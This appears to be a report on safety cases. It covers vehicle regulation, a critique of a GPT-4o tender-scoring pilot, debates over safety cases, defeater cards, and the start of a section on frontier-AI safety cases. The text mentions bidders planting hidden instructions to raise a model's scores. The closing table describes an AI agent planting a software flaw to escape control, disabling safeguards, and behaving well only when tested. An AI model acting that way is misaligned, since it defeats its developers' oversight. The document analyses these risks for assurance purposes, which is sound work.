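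United Nations rules, which many countries use to approve vehicles, cover monitoring and updates. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a manufacturer to monitor safety-relevant incidents, report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle, and correct the gaps it finds. Regulation 156 requires an audited process for software updates, which includes checking whether an update affects anything the authority approved. A broader regulation on automated driving, in the draft that a UN working party approved in January 2026, adds a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, and in-service monitoring and reporting. A track operator has no equivalent of Regulation 156, so it would have to write similar duties into its supplier's contract.

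Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety standard at that of "careful and competent human drivers", which is higher than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. An authorisation covers particular locations and circumstances, so it can allow driving on city streets but not on motorways. The company behind the vehicle stays responsible for how it drives, and ministers can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform and report on it every year.

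The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, and the government was aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027. The Law Commissions, whose proposals led to the Act, had recommended that applicants submit a safety case. The regulations will also have to specify which events a company must report. If they list only collisions and injuries, a car could enter a closed lane eleven times without the company having to report it to the regulator.

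## What does an argument look like for one government AI system?

Lee and colleagues wrote a short safety case for a pilot AI system that helps a government department score tenders, the bids that companies submit for public contracts. The case has enough detail to test most of its steps. Nobody knows a tender's correct score, so the department has no record comparable to the crashes that let Waymo compare its cars with human drivers.

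Before the pilot, two people scored each tender independently against criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk. If their scores differed, they discussed the difference or asked a third party to decide. The pilot replaces one reviewer with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model receives the tender, the relevant policies and the scoring rules, and produces an assessment with reasons.

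### The published case

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the human-only one |
| Comparative argument | Inconsistency was 2.8% between a person and the model, against 3.0% between two people |
| Threshold argument | Inconsistency stays below an acceptance threshold of 5%, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | Both pairs independently assessed 200 synthetic tenders under the same protocol |
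| Conclusion | The department can safely use the model alongside human reviewers or in place of some of them |

The case does well to name the old process as the standard and give figures for both that process and the AI system. Lee and colleagues found that many of the 112 papers they reviewed claimed "no worse" without defining a threshold. The model was also deliberately not trained on past tenders, which is another strength. A model that had learned from earlier decisions would agree with reviewers partly by repeating those decisions, so it would look better in the comparison than it should.

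The top claim covers safety, fairness and reliability, but the published figures cover only inconsistency. Lee and colleagues also measured fairness and the quality of the model's justifications but give no results for either. Their definition of risk has nine parts, including security, privacy and cost, but they subtract only one pair of numbers.

Because procurement policy already accepts the human process, they also decided not to argue that it was a suitable standard. Its acceptance shows that the department may use the process, but not how often the process picks the wrong bidder. British military aviation rules are better on this point because they require an applicant to first consider whether the old performance target is still acceptable.

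### Why agreement can hide mistakes

When two reviewers make the same mistake, they agree with each other, so comparing their decisions doesn't reveal it. Suppose two people each make pass-or-fail decisions on the same 1,000 tenders, and each makes 15 mistakes, never on the same tender. They disagree on 30 tenders, or 3.0%, and a third party reviews those 30, which include every mistake.

The department then replaces one of them with a model that makes 23 mistakes, five of them on tenders that the remaining person also gets wrong. The person is wrong alone on 10 tenders and the model is wrong alone on 18, so they disagree on 28, or 2.8%. Inconsistency has fallen exactly as it did in the pilot, but the model makes about 50% more mistakes than the person it replaced, and no disagreement reveals the five mistakes it shares with the remaining person.

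A polished but weak tender could mislead both a person and a model, leading them to make the same mistake. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 504 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the human reviewers was 0.882, compared with 0.835 among the reviewers themselves. According to the study, this agreement does not rule out systematic bias towards certain kinds of language.

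A model can also agree with experts without evaluating the document. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) found that models' rankings of proposals weakly matched expert scores, and matched them almost as well when the models saw only the title and abstract. It concludes that the scores are guesses based on patterns, not real evaluations. A tender model that worked like this might match reviewers fairly often without checking whether the prices added up.

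Asking another model to settle disagreements might help less than expected. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models on three language tasks and found 50 items on which every model disagreed with the human answer. If the models' errors had been independent, there would have been almost no such items. Some items may have been harder, so the result doesn't show that the models share a particular flaw. Whatever the cause, a department that added a second model would still face the problem of shared errors.

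### Is 2.8% better than 3.0%?

Lee and colleagues do not fully define inconsistency. It can't be the share of tenders on which a pair disagreed, because 2.8% of 200 tenders is 5.6, which isn't a whole number. It might be the share of individual scores that differed, or the average gap between scores. If it is an average gap on a scale from 1 to 5, 2.8% of the range is about a tenth of a point. That average could come from tiny differences on every tender, which hardly matter, or from the largest possible gap on one tender in 36, which matters a great deal.

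Even if both figures were shares of 200 tenders, that sample would be too small to show whether the new process was more consistent than the old one. The difference of −0.2 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.5 to +3.1, so the new process might be much more consistent, or it might double the inconsistency. Both pairs scored the same tenders, so a calculation from the original data could give a narrower interval. But by this rough method, each pair would have to score about 54,000 tenders to show that a difference of 0.2 points was real.

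Lee and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the new process as slightly better. Their top claim requires only that the process be no worse.

The human figure also looks low. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which the correlation between reviewers' scores was only 0.2. Tenders may have clearer criteria than research proposals, so reviewers may agree more. The synthetic tenders may also have been easy to score, or the measure may have ignored small differences.

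*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial by an overlapping team, in which an AI reviewer could replace one of two people who score applications. The team found that people generally agreed with the AI less than they agreed with each other. They give no figures and do not say whether they tested the tender system, so the two results may not conflict. Still, the department should find out why only one of the trials favoured the AI before it relies on a difference of 0.2 points.

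### How much worse is still acceptable?

A claim of "no worse" needs a margin, the largest loss the department would accept. Medical researchers use the same idea, called non-inferiority, when they test a new drug against an established one because a placebo would be unethical. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) advises American drug developers on these designs. A draft guideline from EMA, the European medicines regulator, covers comparisons of risk as well as benefit.

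The researchers choose the margin before they see the results. According to the international guideline quoted in stat-wiki's *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Trial Design*, they call the new drug non-inferior only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes a loss as large as the margin.

Lee and colleagues state the same rule, that the *difference* between the two processes must not exceed the margin. But when they apply it, they compare the 5% margin with 2.8%, the new process's *level* of inconsistency. The table shows how much this matters if inconsistency means the share of tenders on which a pair disagrees.

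| Rule | Highest inconsistency allowed | Extra disagreements per 10,000 tenders | Would the illustrative result pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level must stay below 5% | 5% | 200 | Doubtful, because the 95% interval for 2.8% reaches about 6% |
| The increase must stay below 5 points | 8% | 500 | Yes, because the interval for the difference stops at +3.1 |
| Inconsistency may rise by a tenth | 3.3% | 30 | No, because the interval goes far above +0.3 |

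The result clearly passes only under the loosest rule, which would let inconsistency rise to more than two and a half times the human level. Few people would call that process "at least as reliable". Before the trial, the department should set and record a margin based on consequences, such as how many more contracts it would accept going to the wrong bidder.

The margin in the last row of the table comes from *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test of whether a model can replace one human rater. The test repeatedly samples items that at least three people have rated, draws three human ratings for each, and replaces one with the model's rating. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, the swap increases disagreement by no more than a tenth. *AltRA-Test* corrects its measure for agreement by chance, so the table's 3.3% is only an analogy. The tender office would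 also need a third human reviewer for the trial.

In a test of 18 models on 20 datasets, the models passed in 95 of 201 combinations, even with the best prompting method for each. The result depended more on the task than on the model, so a department can't rely on a model having passed on someone else's task.

Agreement can still be useful evidence. On one dataset with known right answers, the test passed eight of the nine model set-ups that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate. But Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect mistakes that a model shares with people. The test is also unreliable when people barely agree with each other, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Omar and colleagues therefore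 recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

### The same model on parliamentary questions

The published tender figures cover only one set-up of GPT-4o. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how much the set-up matters by having the same model sort 1,200 questions to Britain's prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups. These differed in reasonable ways, such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning first. Yorke compared the results with topics assigned by human coders.

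Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different topics under different set-ups. In one question, an MP asked for help for women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five set-ups filed it under law and crime, while the other three chose social welfare. Both answers are defensible, but a minister who counted questions about crime would get a different total depending on the set-up. Similarly, two departments could report the same consistency for their tender systems and award the same contract to different companies.

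The model's answers also varied between identical runs. Yorke ran one set-up five times, and pairs of runs differed on an average of 2.78% of questions. This is close to the 2.8% inconsistency that Lee and colleagues report between the model and a person. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the tender office should score each tender several times to find out how much of its figure comes from the model's own variation. Chen and colleagues scored each application ten times in their trial and found the results stable.

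All eight set-ups gave the same answer on 908 questions, but that answer differed from the human coding on 191 of them (21%). Some of these differences may be errors in the human labels rather than the models' answers, but agreement among the set-ups clearly did not guarantee a correct answer.

Yorke also simulated a common safeguard, in which people review any answer with a low confidence score. The same cut-off sent 0.9% of answers to a reviewer under one set-up and 41.0% under another. For 10,000 tenders, that would be 90 reviews or 4,100. Part of the gap may come from how Yorke extracted the scores. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the extracted score might not have reflected its confidence in the final answer. A department that copied the rule without checking it could have the same problem.

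The eight set-ups ran about five months before the repeats, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between, so the study can't precisely separate the effects of set-up and time. GPT-4o is also an old model by late 2026, and newer ones may vary less. The tender office would have to measure how much the model it uses varies.

### The claims that are missing

A fuller case would keep the comparison with two human reviewers but add claims about what the comparison leaves out.

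| Missing claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The results hold for real tenders | The model scores current tenders alongside two people, without affecting who wins |
| Reviewers catch serious faults | Both kinds of pair score tenders that contain known faults |
| Bidders can't raise their scores with planted instructions | Scores for the same tender with and without the instructions, including new attacks by outside testers |
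| The remaining reviewer makes an independent judgement | Records showing that the reviewer saved a score before seeing the model's |
| The process treats small and large bidders equally | Separate results by size of company, and tests on identical bids with different company descriptions |
| The department uses the version it tested | A record of the model version, and a new trial when the supplier changes it |
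| A losing bidder can get a wrong score corrected | Appeal files, and fresh scores from people who have not seen the originals |

Testing on synthetic tenders first is sensible because nobody loses a contract if the model fails. But real tenders may have hundreds of pages, badly scanned tables and attachments that contradict each other, so a trial on tidy synthetic ones could miss the hardest cases.

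A tender has no correct overall score, but some questions about it do have a right answer, such as whether an insurance certificate has expired. The department could put one fault of this kind in each of 300 tenders and count how many get past both reviewers. If two people miss 6 and a person with the model misses 18, the new process is worse at finding faults, even though the reviewers agree in all 18 cases. Chen and colleagues suggest saving expensive expert checks for important cases where reviewers disagree. That is efficient, but the department also needs to check some cases where they agree, or it won't find mistakes that both reviewers make.

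A bidder could plant instructions for the model, such as white text on a white page telling it to give full marks. Two human reviewers never had this weakness because they would not see the text. Chen and colleagues assume in their comparison that the AI adds no new kind of risk that overwhelms existing safeguards, but they name planted instructions and data leaks as new risks in their own trial. The tender office would need separate evidence for that assumption.

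If 300 tenders with planted instructions produced no improper increase in score, the department could be 95% confident that those attacks work less than about 1% of the time. But bidders will look for attacks the testers did not try. The department could also remove hidden text before the model reads a tender, and have a person rescore the winning bid from the original document.

In the trial, the person and the model worked independently. In use, the system gives the remaining reviewer its assessment and reasons, and reading these first could lead the reviewer to defer to the model (automation bias). Inconsistency might then fall from 2.8% to 1%, which would look like an improvement on the department's measure. The software should therefore hide the model's score until the reviewer has saved one, and managers should treat a sudden fall in disagreement as a warning.

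A consistent gap between human and AI scores can also distort decisions about when to call in a third reviewer. In Chen and colleagues' example, a third person steps in when two scores differ by more than a full point. If two people would have differed by 0.8 and the model scores 0.4 lower than the person it replaced, the gap could grow to 1.2 and trigger a third review. A shift in the other direction could bring a real disagreement below the limit. Chen and colleagues found that adding AI changed how often third reviews took place.

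*Fairness.* Chen and colleagues found a mild shift in scores that may favour large vendors. An overall average could hide this shift. Omar and colleagues found a similar problem with conversations that people from 13 demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed their test with all the raters pooled, but only one passed in every group.

The government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* warns that AI has no "final version" to validate, so the trial can support the claim only until the model changes, for example through a supplier update.

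Appeals can expose mistakes that both reviewers made, but a losing company may not know enough about the winning bid to suspect an error, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence that there were few mistakes. The department could also rescore a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. For both appealed and sampled decisions, it should check that the model's stated reasons match what the tender contains.

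If this is too much evidence to collect, the department could make a narrower claim. It could keep both human reviewers and use the model to flag tenders that both may have scored too harshly. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* suggests this use for research grants. It would not save a reviewer's time, but the department would still rely on the human review it already accepts. The Spanish funder La Caixa uses models to identify proposals that are unlikely to succeed, with a quick human check for mistakes.

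### Who sets the thresholds?

A British or European department that copied the tender system would have to make many of these choices itself. Yorke analysed 37 documents on how public bodies should use and check AI, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU. They generally expect testing and human oversight but leave important measures and pass marks to the organisations involved:

- The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to set suitable measures and thresholds in advance, without giving the values.
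- The UK government's AI Playbook asks public bodies to choose objective measures, but sets no common threshold.
- A UK testing framework gives an example in which reviewers must find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. For tenders, that could allow almost one bad assessment in five.
- A guide by the UK's National Audit Office and five other audit bodies recommends running the same prompt several times, but does not set a limit on how much the answers may vary.

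This flexibility is as reasonable here as in defence, but it lets an organisation choose a measure that makes its system look better. Yorke raised one set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% just by leaving out the questions on which the eight set-ups disagreed. Yorke found nothing in the relevant passages that specifically addressed this effect.

Yorke proposes a short public-sector assurance record listing the version tested, any cases left out, the errors that different set-ups share, the rule for human review and anything nobody tested. For the tender system, such a record would have shown that the fairness figures were missing. Nobody has yet tested whether these records improve decisions. The analysis covers only what the documents require, not what departments do, and some departments may already check more than they have to.

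Under the AI Act, a public body that builds a system on a model it bought and runs the system under its own name can count as the developer. It must then set thresholds, though it may know little about the model. The UK's template for public transparency records lets departments leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products, so a company that lost a contract might not be able to find out which model scored its bid.

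## How can a reviewer tell a sound argument from a persuasive one?

The published case for the tender system has a clear claim, a sensible comparison and precise figures, so a reviewer who judged only its contents could easily approve it. One of its main weaknesses is that it claims fairness but gives no fairness results, which a reviewer would notice only by looking for what is missing. Reviewers need ways to look for omissions deliberately, because whoever writes a safety case usually wants it to succeed.

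### Leveson's objection

The best-known critic of the method is Nancy Leveson, whose paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) started a long dispute. She summarised her case in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Leveson argued that reviewers have the same bias. A regulator who reads 200 pages on why a train is safe may start from the author's list of hazards and view of which ones matter.

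She also doubted that regulators could do the job, because they would have to judge any kind of argument an applicant chose to make. She knew few people who could do that well, "including myself". A European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand, so they accepted calculations showing that the systems would meet their targets. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were right, he had no answer.

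Staffing is also a problem. By Leveson's count, Norway had about 100 compliance staff for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or one inspector for every 58 installations.

Leveson preferred procedures based on past accidents. In a follow-up message, she argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company doesn't select what to tell the regulator. This seems too strong, because an engineer who carries out a required hazard analysis still has to decide what counts as a hazard, and can overlook the same hazards as an engineer who writes an assurance case.

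Confirmation bias doesn't always determine the conclusion of a safety case. A rail engineer's message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, describes work on a safety case for an emergency door release on a passenger train. An inquiry into a rail accident had recommended the device, and the engineer expected to show that it made the train safer, but the evidence showed that it increased the risk. This is one engineer's account, and the engineer also concedes that an author can ignore unfavourable evidence.

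### Have safety cases reduced harm?

In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied in a review of the paper that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data did not support it. He had helped to develop the offshore safety case rules at the HSE, so he had a stake in the answer. The HSE figures he cited begin in the late 1990s, several years after the rules took effect, so they don't allow a comparison with the years before. The fall in offshore accidents after Piper Alpha fits his view better than hers, though safety cases were not the only change.

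Comparisons between industries don't settle whether safety cases improve safety. Leveson pointed out that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records without them. Wilkinson answered that the Navy runs a few similar types of submarine, whereas many companies run offshore platforms, and almost every platform is different. Detailed rules suit a fleet of near-identical machines much better than a varied one. Leveson also noted that Britain's good record on workplace safety predates its safety cases by at least a century.

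Wilkinson accepted that confirmation bias is a real danger, but he thought a strong regulator could counter it by rigorously challenging each case, and that Leveson had neglected this. He also quoted a 2003 review for the HSE by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before writing one. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. But Vectra reviewed *perceived* benefits, and a company can believe it has become safer when it has not.

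Supporters of safety cases concede that the evidence for them is thin. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at York, where researchers devised GSN. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, they found little serious research on whether the money spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. The main study of whether safety cases work relied on published literature and interviews, and reports from large projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes".

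They argue that the same is true of most safety activities, and that it is more useful to ask when a safety case works better than the alternatives. They sketch a study that would compare three ways of assuring aircraft software: an explicit argument in GSN, a detailed list of hazards, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first test whether engineers understood the hazards better, then count software-related safety events over five years. One hypothesis is that a clearer argument makes little difference for familiar braking software but reduces such events in a new system that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. If so, safety cases would be most useful for systems without a long record, which includes most AI.

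Nobody has run this study, and a small version might be inconclusive. Suppose the fleet with safety cases had five events in five years and an equally large fleet without them had ten. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to safety cases about 15% of the time. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins therefore recommend observing real projects closely as a more practical start.

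Researchers have collected opinions about safety cases and some evidence on how companies use them, but have not reliably measured how much harm safety cases prevent. Complaints about paperwork have also continued long after the Nimrod inquiry. Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* reports that a November 2025 review described the nuclear sector, where safety cases began, as preoccupied with paperwork at the expense of real safety.

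### Attacking the argument

The most direct remedy for confirmation bias is to make someone look for reasons the argument might be wrong. Rushby compares these reasons, called defeaters, to hazards. Reviewers can search an argument for ways it could fail, just as engineers search a design for ways it could cause harm.

When a claim rests on sub-claims, Rushby suggests that the reviewer try to describe a situation in which all the sub-claims are true but the claim is false. An internal crack was such a situation in the first version of the track argument. When a claim rests on evidence, the reviewer tries to imagine a faulty system that would still pass the test.

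Rushby wants authors to add assumptions until the sub-claims logically guarantee the claim above them. A reviewer could then check each reasoning step by asking whether that guarantee holds, and all the remaining doubt would concern the evidence and the assumptions. Rushby admits that nobody knows whether this is feasible for large systems.

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield later developed these ideas into an approach called Assurance 2.0. As *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes it, reviewers test each claim against opposing views, and a challenger has to give reasons and state any assumptions so that others can properly answer the challenge. The project can then answer the doubt with evidence, accept it as a remaining risk, or change the system.

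In one round on the track argument, the operator might claim that the model flags nearly all the defects in its photographs, citing a test in which it flagged 490 of 500. A reviewer asks how the operator found those 500 defects. Inspectors had spotted them all by eye, so the test contains no defects of the kind that inspectors overlook. The model could miss most of those and still score 98%.

The operator records the doubt beside the claim, with the reviewer's reasons and the evidence that would settle it. It also works out how much the doubt could change the result. If inspectors spot 80% of visible defects, the test provides no information about the other 20%. In the worst case, the model misses all of those and finds only 80% × 98%, or about 78%, of all visible defects.

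To address the doubt, the operator sends old rails to a laboratory and looks up the last photographs of each one. The laboratory finds 60 defects that inspectors had missed but that are visible in the photographs. The model flagged 45 of them, or 75%, so its overall rate is about (0.8 × 98%) + (0.2 × 75%), or 93%. If it had flagged 59, the operator could have resolved the doubt.

The operator could accept this and lower the claim to 93%. It would then have to check the claims above, because the model and inspectors together now catch about 89% of visible defects, not 93%. Or it could add a lamp that lights the rail from the side, so that shallow cracks cast a shadow. It would then have to repeat the tests, since the old photographs were taken without the lamp. The record would remain useful for years, for example if a manager proposed removing the lamp to save money.

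A long list of answered doubts can look more impressive than it is. One proposal measures confidence in an argument by the share of doubts its author has answered. Rushby objects that the author can raise this score by adding easy doubts. An argument with 18 of 20 doubts answered scores 90%. Adding and answering 80 trivial doubts raises the score to 98%, but the two serious doubts are still open. It is also impossible to know that the list is complete.

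### Defeater Cards and their first test

Project teams often record doubts badly or not at all, so a later reviewer can't tell who raised a doubt or why someone dismissed it. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each doubt. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good records, and grouped the card's contents under six questions.

| Question | What the card records |
|---|---|
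| What? | The claim or evidence in doubt, and how the doubt came to light |
| Why? | The reasons for the doubt, its assumptions and how serious it is |
| Who? | The expertise of the people, or the tools, that raised and reviewed it |
| When? | The events that would make it matter, and how often they occur |
| Where? | The part of the system and the conditions affected |
| How? | The response, how well it should work, its limits and the remaining risk |

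They tried the card on a small drone and on a "molecular program", a set of DNA strands that react in a planned order. The drone's original safety argument relied on the unstated assumption that combining several sensors would make the drone better at detecting other aircraft. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify errors they share. This is the same weakness as the shared software thread on the Cambrian lines.

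The drone card also shows that a team can fill in every section without fully answering the doubt. The proposed fix stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This should help with glare, which the card lists as a trigger, but not with radar clutter, which it also describes as a cause. The card lists the doubt as open and some risk as remaining. One advantage of the format is that the cause and the response are on the same page, so a reviewer can see the mismatch quickly.

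Gohar and colleagues wrote these cards themselves, along with 12 more for seven systems. They have not tested whether the cards help other people find more faults in a safety case. A fair trial would give two groups of reviewers the same safety case with planted faults, but give the cards to only one group.

The extra work could also leave less time for more useful checks. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that better practice doesn't depend on new notations or tools. Gohar and colleagues themselves warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out serious doubts and records minor ones to make its argument look robust. An outside reviewer who adds their own doubts would make this harder.

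### How much confidence is left after twelve steps?

A reviewer may be fairly sure of every step in an argument and still have good reason to doubt its conclusion. Suppose a top claim depends on twelve steps, and the reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all twelve hold is 0.95¹², or 54%.

The doubts may not be independent. In the worst case they never overlap, so the twelve doubts of 5% add up to 60% and leave the reviewer 40% confident in the whole argument. At the other extreme, all twelve doubts come from one possible mistake that would undermine every step, and the reviewer can be 95% confident. A reviewer who doesn't know how the doubts are related can therefore guarantee only 40% confidence.

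| Confidence in each of 12 steps | Confidence in all 12 if doubts are independent | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 0% |
| 95% | 54% | 40% |
| 99% | 89% | 88% |
| 99.6% | 95% | 95% |

To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the reviewer needs about 99.6% confidence in each step, whether or not the doubts are independent. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence in a step such as "inspectors look at every flag within 24 hours".

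Rushby uses both calculations but considers them too crude and pessimistic to measure confidence in a real case. A conclusion can be true even when one of its supporting steps is false. He finds the calculations more useful for showing the effect of weak steps. With ten independent steps at 99%, lowering one to 50% reduces overall confidence from 90% to 46%, while lowering all ten to 95% reduces it only to 60%. A reviewer with limited time should therefore usually start with the weakest step.

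Evidence can support a claim without supporting everything that follows from it. Rushby borrows an example about a card drawn at random from a pack. Learning that the card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, but no more likely to be red, even though the ace of hearts is red. The evidence bears only on the "ace" part of "ace of hearts". In the same way, the tender system's consistency figures bear on only part of its claim.

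### What Graydon and Holloway found

Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of different claims. Six used methods that separate disbelief from not knowing, and one used a weighted average.

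Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each method's published example, then looked for a similar case in which the method gave an implausible answer. Where possible, they kept the original structure and settings so that nobody could easily blame the result on misuse. They found such cases for nine of the twelve methods. This is not evidence that the other three work, because two had no worked example to reproduce and the third's example was unsuitable for this kind of test.

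In some cases, a high overall score hid missing evidence or evidence against a claim. In others, the score depended on how broadly the author had defined each hazard. A made-up example using a simple average shows both problems. If a railway operator has fully controlled 20 of 21 hazards and ignored the last, its average score is 95%. If it then splits each controlled hazard into two, the average rises to 98%, though the railway is no safer.

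Supporters had tested only two of the methods on people. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged the strength of example arguments. The method's answers typically differed from theirs by 0.66 to 1.10 categories on a five-point scale, about as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers. This is encouraging, but the researchers may have used the same answers to set up the method and to test it. Agreement with students also doesn't show that the method's answers are correct.

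The other test was a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but none had evidence of how accurate it was.

A few bad results don't prove that a method is worse on average than unaided judgement. But its supporters would need controlled experiments or historical studies to show that it is better, and Graydon and Holloway found no convincing ones. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone recommends using them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

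Numbers can still help a reviewer ask better questions. In one of Rushby's examples, a Bayesian network combines test results with a mathematical check of the software. Changing the share of successful tests had little effect on the estimated probability that the software was correct, but more on the estimated probability that the method for deciding between a pass and a fail was reliable. Likewise, a track operator whose model gets a perfect score should check that the answers used to mark it are right.

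### Who should review, and who should pay?

A reviewer from outside the project has less reason to want the argument to succeed, but can still adopt its author's view of the system. One precaution is to give reviewers a description of the system and have them list its main hazards before they read the safety case. Any hazard they listed that the case omits would be an obvious place to start the review. For the tender system, they might have listed "unfair to small bidders" before they saw any figures on consistency.

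Rushby recommends using several reviewers with different points of view, since no one person is likely to know enough. The track argument needs people who understand cracks, image models and shift work. An operator that can't afford three experts for every review could use them only for the first full case and for major changes.

Pay affects how skilled reviewers are as well as how independent they are. Leveson asked whether people with the necessary skills would work for government wages, and Wilkinson thought that British and Australian offshore regulators had higher salaries and status than American ones, at least in the past. A reviewer whom the developer chooses and pays may lose future work by rejecting the case. The deploying institution or a regulator could choose the reviewer instead, and the fee should be the same whatever the verdict.

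Access is often the hardest part. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders may lack critical data, while insiders may have a conflict of interest. Its proposed method lets a reviewer give one of four verdicts on the whole system:

- The reviewer had inadequate access to evaluate it.
- The system falls short of baseline expectations.
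- It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
- It meets best practice.

The verdict of inadequate access is useful because it stops a reviewer from treating missing evidence as a minor gap. The assessor on the Cambrian lines could have given this verdict instead of closing its finding.

### A trial on two real systems

The reviewer interviews people involved with the system, from the managers who commissioned it to the people it affects, and collects data, code and documents. The reviewer then rates each stage of the work on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for how the team worked and what it produced. For example, a team may think carefully about how a tool will fit into an office and still build one that disrupts the work there.

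Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. One labelled business documents at a private firm and was no longer in use. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, and revised their questions and rating scale along the way. They also gave six specialists a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views.

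The researchers report early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system. They call this evidence exploratory and say a real test of effectiveness would be a long randomised study. They carried out both trials themselves, so the trials don't show whether two independent reviewers would reach the same verdict.

The method calls for interviews with the people a system affects, but none of the 11 people interviewed in the trials were from that group. In the housing case, applicants might have known about errors that staff never saw.

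This kind of review complements the search for defeaters but can't replace it. It compares a project with good practice, whereas a safety case makes a claim about a particular system in a particular place. The track operator could have excellent records, well-trained staff and careful tests, and still rely on cameras to find cracks inside the rail, where cameras can't see. The rating scale also gives its categories equal weight, so good ratings in some can obscure a dangerous gap in another. A reviewer should report any such gap separately.

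### Can a language model review the case?

A language model can process a long safety case in minutes, which is attractive when skilled reviewers are scarce. Gohar and colleagues cite several attempts to use models to find defeaters or review GSN arguments. They warn that a model's training can bias its assessments, and they want each card to name any automated tool used so that later reviewers can allow for its weaknesses.

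An operator should measure a model's performance on arguments with known faults before relying on it. Suppose a safety case has 200 steps, five of them faulty. A model that detects 80% of faulty steps and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones would find four faults and raise about 20 false objections, so only one objection in six would be right. The model could still be worth using if the operator's engineers can check 24 objections in a day, because reading all 200 steps would take far longer.

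The same performance would be much less reassuring if the operator used the model to approve the case. One fault in five would get through, and it might be the most serious one. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, since the person who plants them has to think of them first. The operator could add faults that accident investigators found in old safety cases, though a recent model's training data may cover those accidents.

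Using a second model might add little, because models can share errors, as in the tender example. If a supplier used a language model to write its argument, a similar model might find the same weak reasoning convincing.

Checking the logic is easier to automate. Rushby notes that if the sub-claims are meant to guarantee the claim above them, theorem-proving software can check whether they do, but not whether the sub-claims are true. The software could confirm that the track argument follows from its assumptions, even though one of them, that every dangerous defect is visible on the surface, is false. Someone who knows about rails would still have to question that assumption.

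## How have AI developers used these arguments for their own models?

AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments, sometimes before anyone outside the company can use them. The company is then both the supplier and the deploying institution, so application conditions can't get lost in a handover to a customer. However, there is also no customer to question the argument, and the company usually decides whether its own argument is good enough.

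### Cannot, could not, would not

In 2024, *Safety Cases* by Clymer and colleagues and *Safety cases for frontier AI* by Buhl and colleagues brought safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says both papers justified the method by its use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since referred to this work in their safety policies.

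Clymer and colleagues were concerned with catastrophes, which they defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Suppose the feared event is that an AI agent secretly plants a flaw in its developer's software, which later lets it escape the developer's control. A developer could argue against this in three main ways:

| Argument | Claim | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model isn't skilled enough to plant the flaw unnoticed | It manages the task when given better tools than the testers used |
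| Control | Safeguards would catch or stop it | It can switch off the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | It wouldn't try | It behaves well only when it recognises a test |

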